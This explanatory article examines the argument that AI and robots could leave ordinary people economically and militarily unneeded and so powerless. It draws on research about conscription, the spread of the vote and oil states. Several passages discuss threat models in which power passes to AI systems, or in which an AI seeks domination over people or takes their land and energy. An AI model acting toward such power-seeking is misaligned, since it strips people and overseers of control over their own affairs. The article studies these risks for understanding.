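# Loss of human economic and military relevance as a route to disempowerment

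## The argument that people's power rests on being needed

Ordinary people have some influence over governments and employers, and a common explanation is that both need them. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and police. This gives people leverage, because they can harm the interests of those in power by striking, withholding taxes, or refusing to serve or obey.

Some researchers and writers expect AI and robots to take over so much of the work and the fighting that people lose the leverage that comes from being needed. People might keep the right to vote, strike and protest, but those in power would not have to take notice. The result would be disempowerment, in which most or all people lose the ability to command resources or to influence what happens to them. The argument has four premises.

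1. Governments, firms and other institutions serve ordinary people partly because they depend on those people for work, taxes, military service and obedience.
2. AI, together with robots, can end that dependence.
3. Once people have no leverage, those in power can ignore their formal rights or withdraw them.
4. The loss may be irreversible, since people have usually won back lost rights by using leverage, and they would have none left to use.

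A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. Someone might grant that machines will soon do nearly all the work and still expect constitutions, courts and long habit to outlast the leverage that once supported them. Someone else might agree that rights without leverage are worth little, but doubt that robots will be good enough within a lifetime. The word "partly" also matters, because if dependence explains only a small part of why institutions treat people well, ending it does only a little harm.

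### Gradual Disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. In its scenario, companies, officials and consumers replace people with AI one decision at a time, each for a sensible local reason, and together these decisions leave people without control of their civilisation. This does not require any AI system to plot anything, whereas most work on catastrophic risk from AI concerns deliberate misuse or a system that acts against its developers.

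Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of influence. People exercise explicit influence on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Implicit influence comes from being needed and requires no deliberate action. For example, a state that wants a productive workforce has a reason to build schools whether or not anyone campaigns for them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit influence matters more, and they think people overlook it because no society has ever been without it. That is also the main difficulty in testing their claim. Rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxing their people's work, are partial cases, but there has never been a case in which a whole population was unnecessary.

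In the paper's example of someone buying coffee, farmers, hauliers and baristas supply it because the customer has money, which comes mainly from a job. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and pay for work has stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century, so for now the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. If AI takes over the work, people lose their wages, and with them the power to choose what to buy. They also lose the power to strike. Much of people's explicit influence therefore depends on the implicit influence they have because their work is needed.

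They argue that earlier machines did not have this effect because each took over a narrow task. A calculator did the arithmetic, but a person still had to know which sums were worth doing. AI may do both. Firms that keep people in charge would then lose business to firms that don't. Regulation also encourages automation, since minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions apply to human workers and not to software. Expectations speed up the process because few people will spend years training for a job they think is about to vanish, and employers who foresee a shortage of trained people have one more reason to automate.

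Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government has much less interest in its citizens' education and productivity if it is funded by taxes on AI profits instead of on their earnings. Security forces also restrain a government, because they may overthrow it, or stand aside while someone else does, if it treats them too badly or does too much harm to the part of the population they come from. Soldiers, police and officials can also refuse an order, which writers on the subject call defection. Automated forces would weaken both restraints. AI surveillance might also let a state detect unrest and stop it early, which would remove revolution as a last resort.

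People now write, interpret and enforce laws, using discretion at each step. If AI systems take over the drafting and interpreting, statutes could become so complicated that citizens need an AI system to understand them. Citizens would then lose understanding more than bargaining power, though they need both to contest an official decision.

Kulveit and colleagues think that relying on the economy, the state and culture to check one another can backfire. If the economy stops paying people, voters can tax the AI companies and share out the money. But citizens who live on state payments and contribute no taxes lose leverage over the state, which gains leverage over them. They also depend on a government that is itself under pressure to automate. Regulating AI-made culture makes the government the judge of what people may say and hear, while giving voters more direct power would leave government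 more exposed to AI-made culture's influence on voters.

Culture's dependence on people has also limited how long harmful beliefs last. Ideas have only ever spread through people, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could keep such a belief going without those communities.

They also point out that money, law and culture can be used for harmful influence as readily as for helpful influence. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to win favorable policies and public attitudes. AI companies similarly have reason to lobby against rules that would cost them money, and states have reasons to race one another, all without any coordination. But many governments eventually restricted smoking quite severely. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that voters and workers still had some power at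 the time. Examples like this show that economic power can influence politics, but not how often it prevails.

How bad the result would be depends on the kind of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but their share of economic and political influence shrinks towards nothing. The labour share (the part of national income paid to people for work) falls towards zero, while investments, redistribution or a basic income keep everyone comfortable. Elections continue, but the winners take their policies from AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose communities remain marginal in the states around them.

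In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even their basic needs or freedoms. AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or suppliers stop maintaining the supply chains that only humans use. A state that has nothing to gain from its people starts to treat them as a nuisance or a threat.

The step from comfort to destitution is open to question. People who own shares and hold legal title to land do not become poor merely because their part of the economy is small. They become poor if someone can take what they have, or price them out of necessities, and nobody with power has a reason to prevent it. The argument therefore requires property law or redistribution to fail at some point. Kulveit and colleagues support this claim with reasoning about incentives and with analogies, but they have little direct evidence, which is perhaps unavoidable for an event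 without precedent.

Their case for irreversibility is more straightforward. Past regimes seized property, revoked rights and drove people to genocide, but all of them still depended on people. People therefore kept some influence, and a system that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. If a system no longer depends on people, that limit disappears. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. Many populations have lost influence to a dictator for decades, but they regained it because the dictator ruled through people, such as clerks and conscripts.

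The argument assumes that AI keeps improving until it can replace people in most of what they do. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios as a group and notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled when machines could write software but not fix a roof, the need for people would shrink a good deal and then stop shrinking.

### Wiener and Harari

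The worry is much older than current AI. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), wrote in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954) that the automatic machine is "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor". He argued that anyone competing with it would have to accept a slave's terms. He guessed that the new machines would take ten to twenty years to become established, and expected them to cause far worse unemployment than the depression of the 1930s. Automation did spread, but unemployment on that scale did not follow.

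Wiener's political point has held up better. In 1948, a Dominican friar named Dubarle imagined a "machine à gouverner", or governing machine, in *Le Monde*. Wiener feared that one person or a small group would use such a machine to increase their control over everyone else. He thought it would be far too crude to take control by itself.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari combined the economic and military sides of the argument. In a 2015 conversation with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, published in the online magazine Edge, Harari described the 20th century as an age of the masses, in which every human being had value as a soldier and a worker. He said those conditions were passing. Kahneman objected that people without work can still kill people. Harari replied, "Once you are superfluous, you don't have power," and said that medieval peasant uprisings had all failed. In *The rise of the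 useless class*, Harari (2017) gave such people their best-known label, the "useless class", and said they would be unemployable, not just out of work.

The peasants are an awkward example for this argument. They grew the food, so their lords depended on their work almost completely. If they lost anyway, then being needed economically does not by itself give people as much power as the simple version of the argument suggests, and one needs to ask who did the fighting.

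### Workers and soldiers

Economic relevance is how much production and public revenue depend on human work. Military relevance is how much armed force, abroad or at home, depends on human soldiers and police. People can lose one before the other, and what they can still do depends on which one they have left.

| | Rulers need human soldiers and police | Machines can do the fighting and policing |
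|---|---|---|
| Production and revenue need human workers | People can strike and withhold taxes, and the forces sent to stop them can refuse | People can strike and withhold taxes, but nobody is there to refuse the order to break the strike |
| Machines do nearly all the work | A strike costs rulers nothing, but soldiers and police can still refuse orders | People can do neither |

Where rulers need people to work but can use machines to fight, workers could be in a poor position. A strike would still do damage, but its success would depend on how easily force could get people back to work. The journalist Leighton Woodhouse observes in *The Slow Way* that masters exploited serfs and slaves ruthlessly but still had to keep them alive and able to raise children, because production required it. Being needed for work therefore secures some minimum treatment, but a very low one. People in skilled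 jobs that are hard to supervise would presumably do better.

A change in weapons alone can make ordinary people more or less needed. The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 essay series by Drago and Laine, gives an ancient example. Bronze was so scarce that only a small chariot-riding elite could fight with it, and that elite dominated the battlefield. Massed infantry replaced them once armies used iron, which was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population. Power spread out and economic inequality fell, even though most people were still doing much the same farm work.

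In the opposite case, machines do the economic work but humans still serve as soldiers and police, so only the soldiers and police have direct leverage. Everyone else has leverage only because those forces are reluctant to hurt their own relatives and neighbours. A rich government can try to weaken that reluctance by paying its forces well or by recruiting from groups with little sympathy for the protesters.

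Borretti argues in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* that people in the remaining cell have no physical way to withdraw the consent of the governed. They cannot resist economically, because any jobs they still have are not vital, or by force, because armed drones would outmatch humans with rifles. Surveillance would make it hard for them even to organise. On this view, people keep the vote for as long as those who control the machines want them to.

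### Who would rule, and what people would lose

The argument is about ordinary people losing power, and it leaves open who gains it. Harari suggests that power could go to a tiny elite that owns the algorithms, or to the algorithms themselves if they become owners, much as corporations already legally own property. Wiener feared the elite, while Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on power passing to AI systems, because they expect the work to be too fast and complex for people to oversee.

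Rule by AI systems and rule by a small group that owns them might feel alike to the people being ruled, but they call for different precautions. An AI system that reliably does what its owner wants is a safeguard against rule by machines, but it is also what a small group would need to rule without supporters. That group might later lose power too. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which held a strong position at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. Owners who insist on making their own decisions could similarly lose out to owners who let their AI systems decide.

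The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, helps specify what people would lose. He distinguishes power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not, from power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things oneself. Having someone in power over you is not always a loss, since the members of a basketball team can be glad of a strict coach. Bales uses these two meanings of power to define three kinds of disempowerment.

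- Domination means that someone holds illegitimate power over people.
- Incapacitation means that people lose the power to build decent lives, including the power to get food and shelter and form relationships.
- Disenfranchisement means that humanity no longer has a say in the decisions that shape civilisation.

These fit the distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment fairly well. Comfortable people whose opinions no longer count are disenfranchised but not incapacitated, and absolute disempowerment is mostly incapacitation. The fit fails only for rule by a few humans, because Bales writes about takeover by AI systems and so defines disenfranchisement for the species as a whole. A world ruled by a single human dictator would not qualify, even though nearly everyone in it would have lost all influence. Covering such cases requires a version of the definition based on how many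 people have a say.

Bales also argues that being useful may not keep people safe, because an AI system might want power over them either to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. A weak system could not get that power, and a very strong one would have no motive to seek it, since it would gain nothing from human labour and have nothing to fear from human anger. Domination of this sort therefore requires capabilities in between, which he calls the Goldilocks zone, and he is unsure that the zone exists. Even inside it, a system might get what it wanted at less risk through trade than by force.

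People have leverage because they are useful and can cause trouble, and both facts also make them worth controlling. A system with no use for humans has less reason to control them, but Bales notes that it also has one less reason to avoid harming them. It could take the land and energy they live on without dominating them. He considers the existing arguments for radical disempowerment speculative, largely because they require AI systems with enormous, open-ended goals. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, competition between firms and between states takes the place of such goals, which makes the argument less exotic but dependent on competition staying fierce.

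### The race

If the loss is irreversible, what matters is whether people act before it is complete. One can write the condition for success as a sum:

time to recognise the danger + time to decide what to do + time to enforce the decision < time until machines suffice

People may be slow to recognize that they are losing relevance because the early stages can look like success, with a growing economy and better public services. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before machines have taken over every task, so workers who judged by their pay would be misled for years. They propose tracking other measures, such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of large corporate decisions that AI systems make. False alarms are also a problem. Kahneman told Harari that as a graduate student, more than 50 years earlier, he had worried about computers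 displacing people. Harari compared such worries to the boy who cried wolf, but added that the threat gets closer with every generation.

Deciding what to do takes time even when everyone can see the problem. Harari estimates that it took a century or more of wars and revolutions before anyone had workable ideas about what to do with the industrial working class. Enforcing limits on AI is harder still, because the more valuable the AI a rule holds back, the more a company gains by evading the rule. Other countries may also overtake one that limits AI alone, until the strongest economies are those whose people have the least say. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, and concede that no one has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping disempowerment.

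Machines can "suffice", as the inequality requires, without full automation, the state in which machines do nearly all economically valuable work. A small group trying to rule without popular support needs a robot force (enough capable armed machines to hold territory or put down resistance with few human soldiers) and enough income to keep it running. It could still hire human mechanics. AI systems ruling on their own account would need to be self-sufficient, with the mines, factories and power stations to maintain and expand themselves without human labour. That seems likely to come much later, so the deadline for preventing rule by a few humans probably comes first.

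Estimates of how much time is left are little more than guesses. In 2015 Harari declined to choose between 20, 50 and 100 years. David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Woodhouse that he expected the process to happen over the next five years, and he put the chance of human extinction above 50%.

The two sides of the inequality are also linked. People need leverage to decide on measures and enforce them, and automation is eroding that leverage. A measure that a general strike could have forced through early on may therefore be impossible to win later, when the danger has become obvious. In *You Will Eat The Bugs*, Woodhouse imagines a public that turns to the government in panic once job losses have reached every household, and finds that the government no longer has any reason to respond.

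## Mass armies and the spread of the vote

Medieval lords depended on peasants for food but mostly left the fighting to a small class of trained warriors. In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski built a theory of inequality on this kind of difference between economic and military dependence. According to the summary in Liberty and Power's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), he argued that economic power ultimately derives from the power to compel people by force, and that a society's military organisation determines who has that power. He used the military participation ratio, the share of the whole population serving in the armed forces, to measure how widely a society spreads that power.

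A ruler who needs a large part of the population to fight has to arm and train them, and needs them to fight willingly. Andreski thought the masses were most dangerous to a ruling group when the state was fighting for survival, because they could then do great harm by not trying hard. The ruling group therefore has to convince them that they have something of their own to defend. Where weapons are expensive and take years to master, only a few people fight, and those few can take more from everyone else.

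The second pattern may have another cause. *The economics of social stratification in premodern societies* (Rowthorn, Guzmán and Rodríguez-Sickert, 2011) reproduces it with a model in which warriors must pay to train and equip their children. When weapons are more expensive, there are fewer warriors, and each has a larger income advantage over the peasants. In the model, this advantage comes from the cost of raising a warrior and its effect on family size, not from bargaining.

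Britain in the First World War shows how to calculate the ratio. Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, report that it mobilised 6.2 million men, from a population of roughly 47 million:

military participation ratio = 6.2 million ÷ 47 million ≈ 13%

Germany and France each reached about 20%. These figures count everyone who served at any point in the war, so they are higher than the share in uniform on any one day. Our World in Data's *Military personnel as a share of total population* (2026) gives yearly shares from 1816 to 2022.

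### Railways and missiles

If military need helped ordinary people win the vote, it matters when and why rulers began to need so many of them. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) collected army sizes for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They concentrated on the 443 cases in which one of these countries was at war in a given year.

| Century | Average army in war years | Average share of population |
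|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Armies grew fivefold over the first three centuries, but population grew too, and the share of people in uniform hardly changed. That share doubled in the 20th century, mainly because of the two world wars.

Onorato and colleagues attribute the rise of mass armies to railways. An army on foot had to live off the land it crossed or haul food by wagon, and Napoleon's troops moved fast partly because they would have starved if they stayed in one place. An army of millions could not have fed itself this way. France made the first significant military use of railways in its Italian campaign of 1859. From that year on, wartime armies were larger by about 2 million men on average, and the share of the population in uniform rose by 2.1 percentage points. Across the thirteen countries,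 neither measure showed a clear change after the French Revolution, which many historians treat as the start of the mass army.

The trend reversed around 1970, when cruise missiles became practical and armies needed fewer men on the battlefield to destroy a target. The share in uniform fell by 2 percentage points, roughly to its pre-1859 level.

Onorato and colleagues also tested the technologies directly, because dates alone are weak evidence. Each extra thousand kilometres of railway track was associated with about 44,000 more wartime troops, and countries with cruise missiles mobilised 1.3 percentage points less of their population. Controlling for these measures removes most of the 1859 jump in army size but less than half of the jump in the share of the population mobilised. The evidence on missiles is weaker because great powers fought few wars after 1970 and because nuclear weapons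 give similar results, so the data cannot show which weapon made the difference. The results also change noticeably when the two world wars are excluded.

Railways also changed who served. Earlier armies took mostly the poor, and even under conscription a rich man could often pay a substitute. Austria-Hungary made conscription universal in 1868 and Russia in 1874. Britain followed in 1916 and the United States in 1917. For about a century, largely for technical reasons, governments needed ordinary men as soldiers more than ever before. If this need produced political rights, the vote should have spread in that period, and if it also kept those rights in place, they should have weakened afterward.

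### Why rulers might give up power

The economists Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni argue that governments with conscript armies had to offer their people something in return. In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), they list public goods, less extraction of wealth by the elite, and policies to create a shared national identity, but not the vote. A ruling elite that can buy loyalty with schools or pensions seems to have no reason to hand over power as well.

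Ticchi and Vindigni offer an explanation based on soldiers' effort, which conscription cannot compel. In their model, a rich elite rules a poorer majority who do the fighting, and the country loses a war unless enough of them fight hard. Defeat permanently costs everyone a fixed share of their income. The elite can motivate the soldiers by promising them money or the vote, which the soldiers would then use to tax the rich.

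A promise of money is hard to believe because the elite has to keep paying long after the war. Just after a war, another one is fairly likely, and the elite has reason to pay since it will need soldiers who trust it. Once peace looks secure, it gains more by stopping. A promise of the vote solves this problem because the elite has to keep it only once, straight after the war, while it still fears the next one. From then on, the majority sets the taxes.

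The elite's response depends on how much it would lose if defeated. If it would lose little, it concedes nothing. If defeat would be ruinous, even a promise to pay soldiers is credible, because the elite can never risk breaking it, so it pays them and keeps power. The elite extends the vote to soldiers when the threat is between these extremes and fighting is hard enough on them that they demand a lot in return.

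Ticchi and Vindigni use this to explain Prussia, which had enemies on several sides and few natural borders. It abolished serfdom in 1807, the year after Napoleon crushed its army at Jena, and made long military service compulsory in 1814. The German Empire introduced sickness insurance in 1883, accident insurance in 1884 and pensions in 1889. All men could vote for its parliament from 1871, but Prussia dominated the upper chamber, and a weighted voting system kept the rich in control of Prussia itself. The sea protected Britain, so its elite faced the moderate threat that leads to democracy.

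The account fits both countries, but partly because nobody can measure how damaging a defeat would have been. One could as easily argue that the sea made Britain safe enough for its elite to concede nothing.

*Democracy and International Conflict* proposes a link between war and the vote that does not require the new voters to fight. Poorer citizens pay less of the tax bill for weapons, so they will vote for more weapons. A rich elite that gives these citizens the vote therefore makes its country a tougher opponent.

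### The threat of revolt

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) considers a different danger to the elite, its own population. The model also involves promises that nobody believes. The poor can threaten a revolution only occasionally, perhaps in a bad year when they happen to be well organised. The elite can calm them by sharing out money, but everyone knows the payments will stop when the threat passes. Giving the poor the vote lets them set taxes themselves, so the money keeps coming.

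Let T be the most that a poor person can gain from redistribution in one year, and q the chance that revolution is a real threat in any later year. Let β, a number between 0 and 1, be how much people value next year's income compared with this year's. For a poor person in a year of threat:

gain from the vote = T ÷ (1 − β)

gain from the elite's best promise = T + βqT ÷ (1 − β)

People who have the vote receive T every year, while those who have only a promise receive it now and later only in years when they could revolt. Suppose T is £2, β is 0.9, and a revolution would be worth £10 to each poor person. The vote is then worth £20. If the threat of revolution returns in one year out of ten, the promise is worth £3.80, so the poor will revolt unless they get the vote. If it returns in eight years out of ten, the promise is worth £16.40, and they will accept it instead of the vote.

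Oddly, this implies that the better organised the poor are, the less likely they are to get the vote, because a constant threat makes the elite's promises believable. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this is one reason why Germany, which had Europe's most developed socialist party, got a welfare state first. Ticchi and Vindigni attribute the same fact to Germany's foreign enemies, so the German case does not show which explanation is right.

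Both theories have some statistical support. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) used revolutions in neighbouring countries to measure how threatened a government would feel. They found strong evidence that the threat of revolution was a cause of voting reform in Europe between 1820 and 1938.

Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018) tested the military explanation in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*. They looked at countries where some men still lacked the vote, and found 47 extensions in 1,371 country-years. They then estimated the chance of an extension to more men in a given year:

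| | Peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| No conscription | about 1.5% | about 1.5% |
| Conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

The difference between 1.5% and 2.3% is not statistically significant. Conscription seems to have mattered only when conscripts were at risk of being killed, as one would expect if governments were granting the vote in return for sacrifice. The effect is real but narrow. Conscription had no similar link with votes for women, whom almost no country drafted, and it did not make a dictatorship more likely to become a democracy.

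Causation may also run the other way, with the vote making people readier to serve. In the great-power data, democracies mobilised over 1 percentage point more of their population than other governments did. Ingesson and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing each year's reforms with the previous year's conscription, but a government that expects a long war could plan both together.

### Britain in 1918

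Britain widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. It had no conscription in those years and fought no war on the scale of the Napoleonic Wars. On the eve of the First World War, property and residence rules still excluded about four in ten men. The residence rule became an embarrassment during the war because men who left home to fight could lose their vote.

The British Parliament introduced conscription in 1916 and passed the Representation of the People Act in February 1918, nine months before the fighting ended. The act abolished the property requirement for men and gave the vote to women over 30 who met a small property test. The number of voters rose from 8 million to 21 million, about three quarters of all adults.

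Some of the terms look like a reward for military service. Most men could vote at 21, but those who had served in the war could vote at 19. Conscientious objectors lost the vote for five years. Parliament also acted while it still needed soldiers at the front, which fits a bargain with them better than a fear of what they might do when they came home.

Women fit this pattern less well, because they were not subject to conscription but made up more than 8 million of the 13 million new voters. Ingesson and colleagues think women got the vote mainly for their part in the war effort, and Ticchi and Vindigni also treat it as given in return for taking over men's jobs. But many of the women in the munitions factories were under 30 and did not get the vote. Women got it on the same terms as men only in 1928, when Britain was at peace and had no conscripts.

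People were also thinking about revolution, as the Russian monarchy had fallen in 1917, less than a year before the act became law. By giving soldiers the vote in early 1918, the government was both rewarding and calming them, and I doubt that studying one act, in however much detail, could separate the two motives.

### Votes without mass armies, and mass armies without votes

Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) explain Britain's earlier reforms by a conflict within the elite. Politicians can win by handing favours to small groups when few people vote, but as the electorate grows, the favours have to be spread among too many people, and clean water or paved streets win more support. Members of the elite who did badly out of the old system could therefore gain from letting more people vote, even without any threat from the poor. Ticchi and Vindigni accept that this kind of conflict,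 together with the fear of revolution, drove the British reforms of the 19th century, and they apply their own theory only from the world wars onward.

Even in the period of the world wars, Ticchi and Vindigni's list of reforms includes three countries that stayed neutral in the First World War: Denmark (1915), Sweden (1918) and the Netherlands (1919). They had conscripts and dangerous neighbours, so fear of war may have contributed to the reforms, but their soldiers had not made the sacrifice that British soldiers had. French soldiers had made that sacrifice, yet French women did not get the vote until the end of the Second World War.

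Women got the vote later in Switzerland. The country required military service of men and had let them vote since 1848. In 1959 male voters rejected votes for women in a referendum by about two to one, and they accepted in 1971. The long delay fits Andreski's theory, because the army did not need women. The eventual change is harder for the theory to explain, because Switzerland still did not need women as soldiers.

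Dictatorships have also raised mass armies without sharing power. The Soviet Union fought the Second World War with millions of conscripts, but did not hold an election with any real competition until more than forty years later. Communist China has had conscription since the 1950s. Such governments can motivate soldiers with fear, patriotism or material rewards. Rulers who need mass armies may have to give people something in return, but it need not be the vote. Onorato and colleagues note that Chinese communist soldiers in the 1940s fought after land reform had stripped the landlords of their privileges.

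Military service does not win every group the same rights. Yagil Levy calls a group's ability to turn military service into rights "convertibility", and treats the participation ratio as only one of five factors that affect it. Black Americans served in both world wars, yet Southern states kept most of their Black citizens from voting until the 1960s.

### After conscription

Britain ended conscription in 1960, the United States in 1973 and France around 2000. Today fewer than one American in 200 is on active military duty. None of these countries took the vote away from the people it no longer drafted. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 just before it ended the draft and has kept it there.

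Ingesson and colleagues found that democracies with conscript armies were no less likely to collapse or suffer a coup than democracies with professional ones. Argentina had conscription when its armed forces overthrew elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976. A coup depends more on the officers than on whether the ordinary soldiers are conscripts.

Military need therefore seems to help people win rights, but does not seem necessary for keeping them. That counts against the simplest version of the disempowerment argument, in which rights disappear soon after the need for people does. However, citizens of these democracies lost only part of their military leverage. Their governments still needed them as workers and taxpayers, and the smaller armies were still made up of people who could refuse to fire on a crowd. Andreski was gloomy about what would happen as organised forces gained a greater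 advantage over unarmed people. He expected that even a liberal country such as the United States would probably abandon its traditions if it came to dominate the world.

Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take the vote back once people have it, on the grounds that people are harder to exclude after they have formed political parties. If a revolt were never possible again, the elite in their model would have no reason to grant new rights. Existing rights would last only as long as removing them remained difficult for some other reason, such as divisions within the elite or officials' loyalty to the law.

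## Oil states, whose governments need little from their people

Democracies that ended conscription still needed their people as workers and taxpayers. Some oil exporters need their people much less, so they are the closest existing test of what happens when a government can fund itself without its people's work. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2018), oil extraction in a Middle Eastern oil exporter might employ only 2 or 3% of the workforce and still provide 80% of the government's income.

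Economists call income "rent" when it comes mainly from owning something scarce, such as an oilfield, and takes little work to earn. Every economy has some rent. Hazem Beblawi's *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (1987) gave the usual definition of a rentier state, in which the rent comes from abroad and goes mainly to the government, and only a few people generate it while the majority distribute or spend it. The foreign source matters because a class living on domestic rent needs other people in the country to produce something, whereas money from foreign buyers can support a country that produces little else.

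The political scientist Giacomo Luciani and others used this idea to explain why rich oil states had not become democracies. A government that sells oil abroad can tax its people lightly or not at all, and people who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in government spending. The government can also use oil revenue to give potential opponents jobs and subsidies, and to keep businesses and associations dependent on it, so few groups can organise on their own. If people protest anyway, it can afford soldiers and police. The Carnegie Endowment describes an implicit bargain in which Arab governments provided welfare, jobs and security in exchange for political quiet.

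The idea that taxation leads to representation is disputed. It comes from the history of England and France, where rulers who needed money supposedly had to grant their subjects a voice. Boucoyannis (2015) argues in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation* that representation emerged where the state was already strong, rather than where it was short of money. John Waterbury, who studied the Middle East, found that heavy taxes there had caused revolts but no pressure for democracy. If they are right, oil money could still protect a ruler by paying for patronage and repression, but the absence of taxes would matter less.

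### Does oil hold back democracy?

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) gave the theory its first thorough statistical test, using data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Ross scored each country's government from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and compared the score with the country's fuel exports five years earlier, as a share of GDP. He adjusted for income, religion, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the country's own earlier score. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much countries typically differ) in fuel exports went with a fall of 0.49 points in the democracy score. For the countries most dependent on oil, such as Kuwait and Nigeria, the corresponding fall was about 1.5 points.

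Exports of metals and other minerals had a similar effect, while food and other farm exports did not. Rentier theory predicts this difference, because farming employs many people and most of the income goes to them rather than to the state. Oil also did less harm in richer countries. Ross estimated the effect on a country of 20 million people that began exporting $10 billion of oil a year. It would lose 0.93 points if its income per person was $800, but only 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

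He found some evidence for each part of the theory, although together they explain only a small part of the effect. Governments that relied more on personal and corporate taxes were more democratic. Controlling for taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%, controlling for government spending reduced it by 7%, and controlling for military spending reduced it by 6%. Oil exporters spent more on their armed forces but did not have significantly more people in them.

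Oil states may also differ from other countries in ways that Ross did not measure. Comparing each country only with itself at other times removes the influence of differences that never change, such as geography. Ross reported in a footnote that when he did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) based their challenge to the theory mainly on this kind of comparison, using data going back to 1800. Across 163 countries, they found no sign that oil made governments less democratic, and some sign of the opposite. They also looked at 53 resource-dependent countries individually. Resource wealth was associated with less democracy in eight and more democracy in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26.

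Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and replied that for most of those two centuries, governments did not get the oil money. Before 1918, no country produced $100 worth of oil per person in a year. In most exporting countries, foreign companies kept most of the rent until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept contracts that were better for the state. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

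Transitions to democracy followed the same timing. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democracies at more than twice the rate of those with it. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as producers, non-producers were five times as likely as producers to become democratic.

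Andersen and Ross also found a flaw in the 53 case histories, where Haber and Menaldo omitted countries without oil from the comparison. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil changed much more in the same years, so the oil states' progress doesn't show that oil was harmless. Lall (2017), which used statistical methods to fill gaps in the data, supports Andersen and Ross on the timing.

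The size of the effect is less certain. Over five years, about $2,600 of extra oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 if the change began in 1980, but by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. Even with the later date, oil explains only about 3% of the variation in democracy scores over time within oil-producing countries.

If oil money keeps rulers in power, their hold on power should weaken as it runs down. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries past their peak year of production and found that 33 were more democratic ten years later. Much of the world was also becoming more democratic, so the more useful figure is the increase relative to the trend among these oil producers, which was about 9 percentage points after 15 years. Government revenue fell, pro-democracy protests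 became more common, and governments did not respond with more violence. These countries were still much less democratic than countries without oil.

The study's finding fits the idea that governments listen to people when they need them. A simpler explanation is that a government that loses its oil income has less money for supporters and police. The study cannot separate the two explanations, because losing oil income also makes a government need its taxpayers more. AI revenue might both free a government from relying on taxpayers and pay for its security forces.

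Researchers still disagree about whether there is a political resource curse. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, point to large differences between regions and substantial evidence against it. In Guyana, democracy has weakened during the oil boom that followed ExxonMobil's discovery of vast offshore deposits in 2015, but Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, think longstanding political tensions explain this better than oil does.

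Another possibility is that oil strengthens whatever kind of government is already in place. *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, by Brooks and Kurtz, lists this among the newer theories, and Andersen and Ross cite studies in which oil keeps dictatorships from becoming democracies but has no effect, on average, on existing democracies. The disempowerment argument is that people who already have political rights will lose them, but the evidence from oil is mainly about people who never won them.

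### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Governments with oil money have differed widely in how they treat their people. The figures below come from *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), which takes those for Oman and Equatorial Guinea from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog.

| | Norway | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government when the oil money arrived | Stable democracy | Absolute monarchy | Dictatorship |
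| Oil income | About 30% of state revenue | Just over $8,000 of resource rents per person a year, 1995–2014 | About the same as Oman |
| What happened to ordinary people | A public fund worth over $300,000 per person | Child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 | Infant mortality fell from 263 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 109 in 2010 |

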